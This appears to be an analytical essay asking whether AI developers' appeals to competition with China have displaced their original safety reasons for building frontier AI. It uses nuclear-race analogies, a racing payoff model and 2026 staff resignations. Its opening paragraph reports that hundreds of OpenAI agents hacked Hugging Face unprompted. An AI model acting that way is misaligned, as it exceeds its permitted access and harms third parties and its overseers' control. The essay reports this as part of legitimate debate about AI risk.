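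AI developers themselves say the threat from careless development has grown. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei wrote that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if this one had been its own. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that he thinks Anthropic has avoided anything as bad partly through luck. If he is right, the danger is still a good reason to want careful developers, but a company has less reason to assume it is one.

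The third question is whether the decision to continue came before the new reason. OpenAI cited DeepSeek in March 2025, more than two years after it released ChatGPT. It had continued in the meantime without making that argument, so concern about China can't be why its leaders continued, unless they had it in mind all along. Musk and Brockman did discuss China in 2017, but Musk was worried about theft.

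By Amodei's account, China was a latent reason for years. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that he had long felt that keeping the United States ahead was very important, and that he was only now talking about it. This is a recollection he offered while defending export controls, but Anthropic's 2023 warning about races between nations gives it some support.

Staying ahead of China is an unlikely reason for the founding of OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's founders meant to share much of their research, which would have helped Chinese developers as much as anyone else. Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, which a company founded to stay ahead of China would have been unlikely to do. Someone could easily start a company to compete with China today, so the answer to the fourth question depends on the year.

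Whether this reason is enough today depends on what a Chinese lead would mean. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, when energy, manufacturing and alliances matter too.

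### When it pays to race

The fact that competitors are hurrying does not prove that hurrying is in one's own interest, even for a developer that cares only about itself. Suppose that a developer can either race or take care, and that its competitor will race regardless. Racing raises the developer's chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 percent. First place is worth 100 and second place 40, but everyone gets nothing if anyone loses control of the technology. The chance of that is 5 percent if the developer takes care and 20 percent if it races. Taking care is then worth

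0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 66.5

and racing is worth

0.80 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40) = 65.6

so the developer should take care although its competitor does not. The numbers are illustrative, and small changes can reverse the answer.

| Value of second place | Risk if careful | Risk if racing | Value of care | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 20% | 66.5 | 65.6 |
| 10 | 5% | 20% | 52.3 | 58.4 |
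| 10 | 20% | 50% | 44.0 | 36.5 |

Much therefore depends on how bad it is to come second. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, think it is not very bad, because knowledge about AI spreads quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek had mastered the approach four months later. A leader that speeds up may also speed up its competitors. They concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but these depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are harder to copy.

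Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes a similar point about electricity and cars, which gave no country lasting dominance. It allows for one main exception, in which AI suddenly starts to improve itself without limit and a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. But in that case nobody would have time to correct a faulty system before it became far more powerful, the situation in the table's last row. Amodei thinks self-improvement has already begun. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it.

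Being ahead can still matter in a competition with no finish line, because a country with slightly worse weapons may lose a war that breaks out while it is behind. So these arguments are stronger against racing regardless of the consequences than against trying to keep a lead. They also count against giving up on agreements. People who assume their rivals are bound to race have little reason to ask whether those rivals would also rather slow down.

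### The case that AI follows the pattern

The rival that AI companies fear will win keeps changing, but each company still concludes that it should be at the frontier. OpenAI's feared rival, for example, has changed from Google to Musk to DeepSeek. A conclusion that stays the same when the reason for it changes deserves suspicion, as Teller's support for the Super did.

The newer reason, fear of China, can also give a company reason to hurry when fear of unsafe AI would have given it reason to wait, as Anthropic did in 2022. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can give companies that neglect safety "a convenient alibi", and they quote technology lobbyists who cited the race with China in support of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

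The people who make the argument also stand to gain from it. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public while they compete with each other and with Chinese companies. An executive in that position has an incentive to believe the world needs the company to keep going.

People working on AI could be sincere and still be mistaken, as two well-meaning experts were in the earlier races. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years, but then campaigned for a bomb because he believed Germany might get one first. Daniel Ellsberg wrote a school essay against nuclear weapons in 1944. In the late 1950s he began working seventy-hour weeks at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack. He recalled in his memoir that he would gladly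 have done it without pay. Both men thought they were in a desperate race with a totalitarian power, but neither rival had a program on the scale they feared.

One lesson is to find out whether a rival is really racing before joining in. Good intelligence may keep people from starting a race, but it is less likely to make them stop one. Rotblat seems to have been right that his colleagues could have drawn the same conclusion about Germany as he did from what they already knew, yet most of them stayed. The United States also kept building missiles after its satellites had disproved the missile gap.

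The comparison is weaker for today's AI companies. Szilard and Ellsberg were wrong about their opponents from the beginning, whereas rationale substitution happens after the original threat has gone. AI developers can also try out each other's models, so they are less likely to mistake an imaginary competitor for a real one.

### The case against

The argument from competition is an old one. Altman used it in his first email to Musk, and Anthropic warned about races between companies and nations in 2023. China's developers are real and, by Anthropic's estimate, several months or more behind, whereas the Alsos mission found that Germany had no bomb program. The danger of careless AI development also remains, so Anthropic does not need a new reason to replace it.

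People who cite competition with China also don't always argue for developing AI faster. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by using export controls to hold back its adversary, as well as by accelerating.

In September 2026 Amodei went further and called for the whole industry to slow down. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian countries. If concern about China had replaced concern about safety in his thinking, he would have had little reason to propose this.

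But Amodei's plan would not stop anyone from training models, and he wants to preserve the American lead. The plan suggests that safety still matters to him, but it is weaker evidence that safety outweighs everything else. The same is true of the safety research the companies still publish, because research costs a developer much less than delaying a model, and some of it improves the product.

Congress paid for the atomic bomb, so Groves needed no customers. Anthropic is a private company and can't study frontier models for long without revenue, so it would have needed commercial arguments even if its original reason had never weakened. Using them therefore doesn't show that the original reason has gone. But investors expect a return whether or not the threat remains, which gives a company a reason to continue that the Army did not have.

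### Whether profit explains more

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that every emerging technology "bends toward money" unless regulation changes what is profitable. He points out that Anthropic was preparing its share sale and, in his view, winning the AI race when Amodei, its chief executive, offered a plan for governing it. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but still thinks the industry should not regulate itself.

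The profit motive explains well why OpenAI carried on after Google lost its lead, since OpenAI had a popular product by then. It also helps explain why Google dropped its promise not to build weapons. It explains less well when the arguments changed. OpenAI needed money in both 2023 and 2025, but it began to cite DeepSeek only after DeepSeek released a strong model. The profit motive also does not easily explain why Anthropic gave up customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party or refused the Pentagon's terms.

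A defender of the profit explanation could reply that even a slowdown may be profitable, because the leader is more likely to stay ahead if every developer has to keep to the same pace. Amodei himself presents it as a benefit that developers could slow down together "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But if profit can explain both speed and restraint, hardly anything a company says could be evidence against that explanation. Profit more convincingly explains why a company keeps looking for reasons to continue, while events such as DeepSeek's success determine which reasons it finds.

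### Staff who signed, left or stayed

In July 2026 employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI might soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing such research. An early copy listed 1,171 names, and Axios later counted more than 1,200.

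The 2026 appeal resembles Szilard's petition more than Rotblat's resignation. Both groups of signatories kept working. Szilard's did not ask anyone to stop making bombs, and the 2026 group asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. The main difference is that the 2026 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as if Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had signed Szilard's petition. Their support makes the warning more credible, but it is odd that people who could slow their own companies are asking the government for help. They explained that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

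Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then, for only a few months, at Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he gave up his equity to leave. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, but did not call it fake.

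Coxon, like Rotblat, rejected a reason that kept his colleagues at work. But Rotblat left because the danger that had brought him to Los Alamos was gone, while Coxon left because he thought the danger was getting worse. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes a post in which Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly. He denied that the race justified what the company was doing, without denying that there was a race. His resignation therefore counts as a "no" to the fifth question but is little help in answering the second.

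The two men also left under very different conditions. Rotblat did not publish his reasons until forty years later, while Fortune reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a greater than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence, yet he stayed at the company. Rotblat's colleagues stayed on the bomb project for reasons such as curiosity and the wish to save American lives, but few of them can have thought it was so likely to kill everyone.

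Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, describes a reason for staying that isn't on Rotblat's list. He says many safety researchers feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton resolved this dilemma by moving to METR, which evaluates AI companies' systems from outside. He thinks the public can't support restraint unless it can see what happens inside the companies.

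On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, called on researchers who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. This resembles Feynman's confession that he had stopped thinking. Bengio rejected the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China. He also rejected each American company's argument that it must get there first because only it would behave morally. He thinks no country or company is ready to build AI safely.

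Bengio granted that employees have real reasons to stay, especially their access to information and resources. But he also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who accept that the race is happening and just try to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Those people are unlikely to use their access to change the company's direction. Bengio does have an interest in persuading employees to leave, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI, and says it needs people like them.

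Amodei (2026) makes the fullest recent case for staying in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He argues that a careful company makes the whole industry safer because others copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If so, a researcher's choice of employer matters, which answers the fear that any individual is easily replaced. But the same mechanism should work in reverse, since a researcher who leaves and says why also tells the company what it must change to keep its staff.

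Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo replied that the two agree only about the danger, since Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei's plan allows progress to continue. paddo's objection is fair, though Amodei had at least moved towards Coxon's position in September.

### The US-China talks as a test

After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that the two sides saw a need for some joint guardrails, but he did not describe any. The rivalry continues, so the companies can still cite it as a reason to build AI. If a later agreement substantially reduces the rivalry, the companies' response will be better evidence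 of whether AI follows the same pattern than anything they have published so far.

| If this explanation is right | The companies will respond to an agreement by |
|---|---|
| China has replaced an earlier reason | Keeping up the pace and finding another rival or benefit to justify it |
| China is an added reason | Slowing down, while still citing careless developers as a reason to build |
| Profit matters most | Supporting terms that protect their sales and resisting those that reduce them |

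Developers' actions after an agreement to slow down will be more informative than their arguments. Amodei has talked about curing disease since the start of his career, so he would not be inventing a new reason if he said more about it then. He has also already said that the United States should maintain export controls while it seeks to coordinate with China on safety, so continuing to defend them would not show that he was looking for an excuse. It would be more revealing if the competitor that developers had blamed for their haste agreed to slow down, and they still trained and released models as fast as before.

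Even if the United States and China reached an agreement, AI developers might have an honest reason to continue. American companies would still be competing with one another, and an agreement helps only if each side believes the other will keep it. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 ban on biological weapons partly because it wrongly assumed that the Americans would cheat. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a developer that continued sincerely doubted China's word or was looking for an excuse.

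The companies could make the test fairer by saying now what kind of agreement would lead them to slow down, and by how much. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, but that condition doesn't depend on China.
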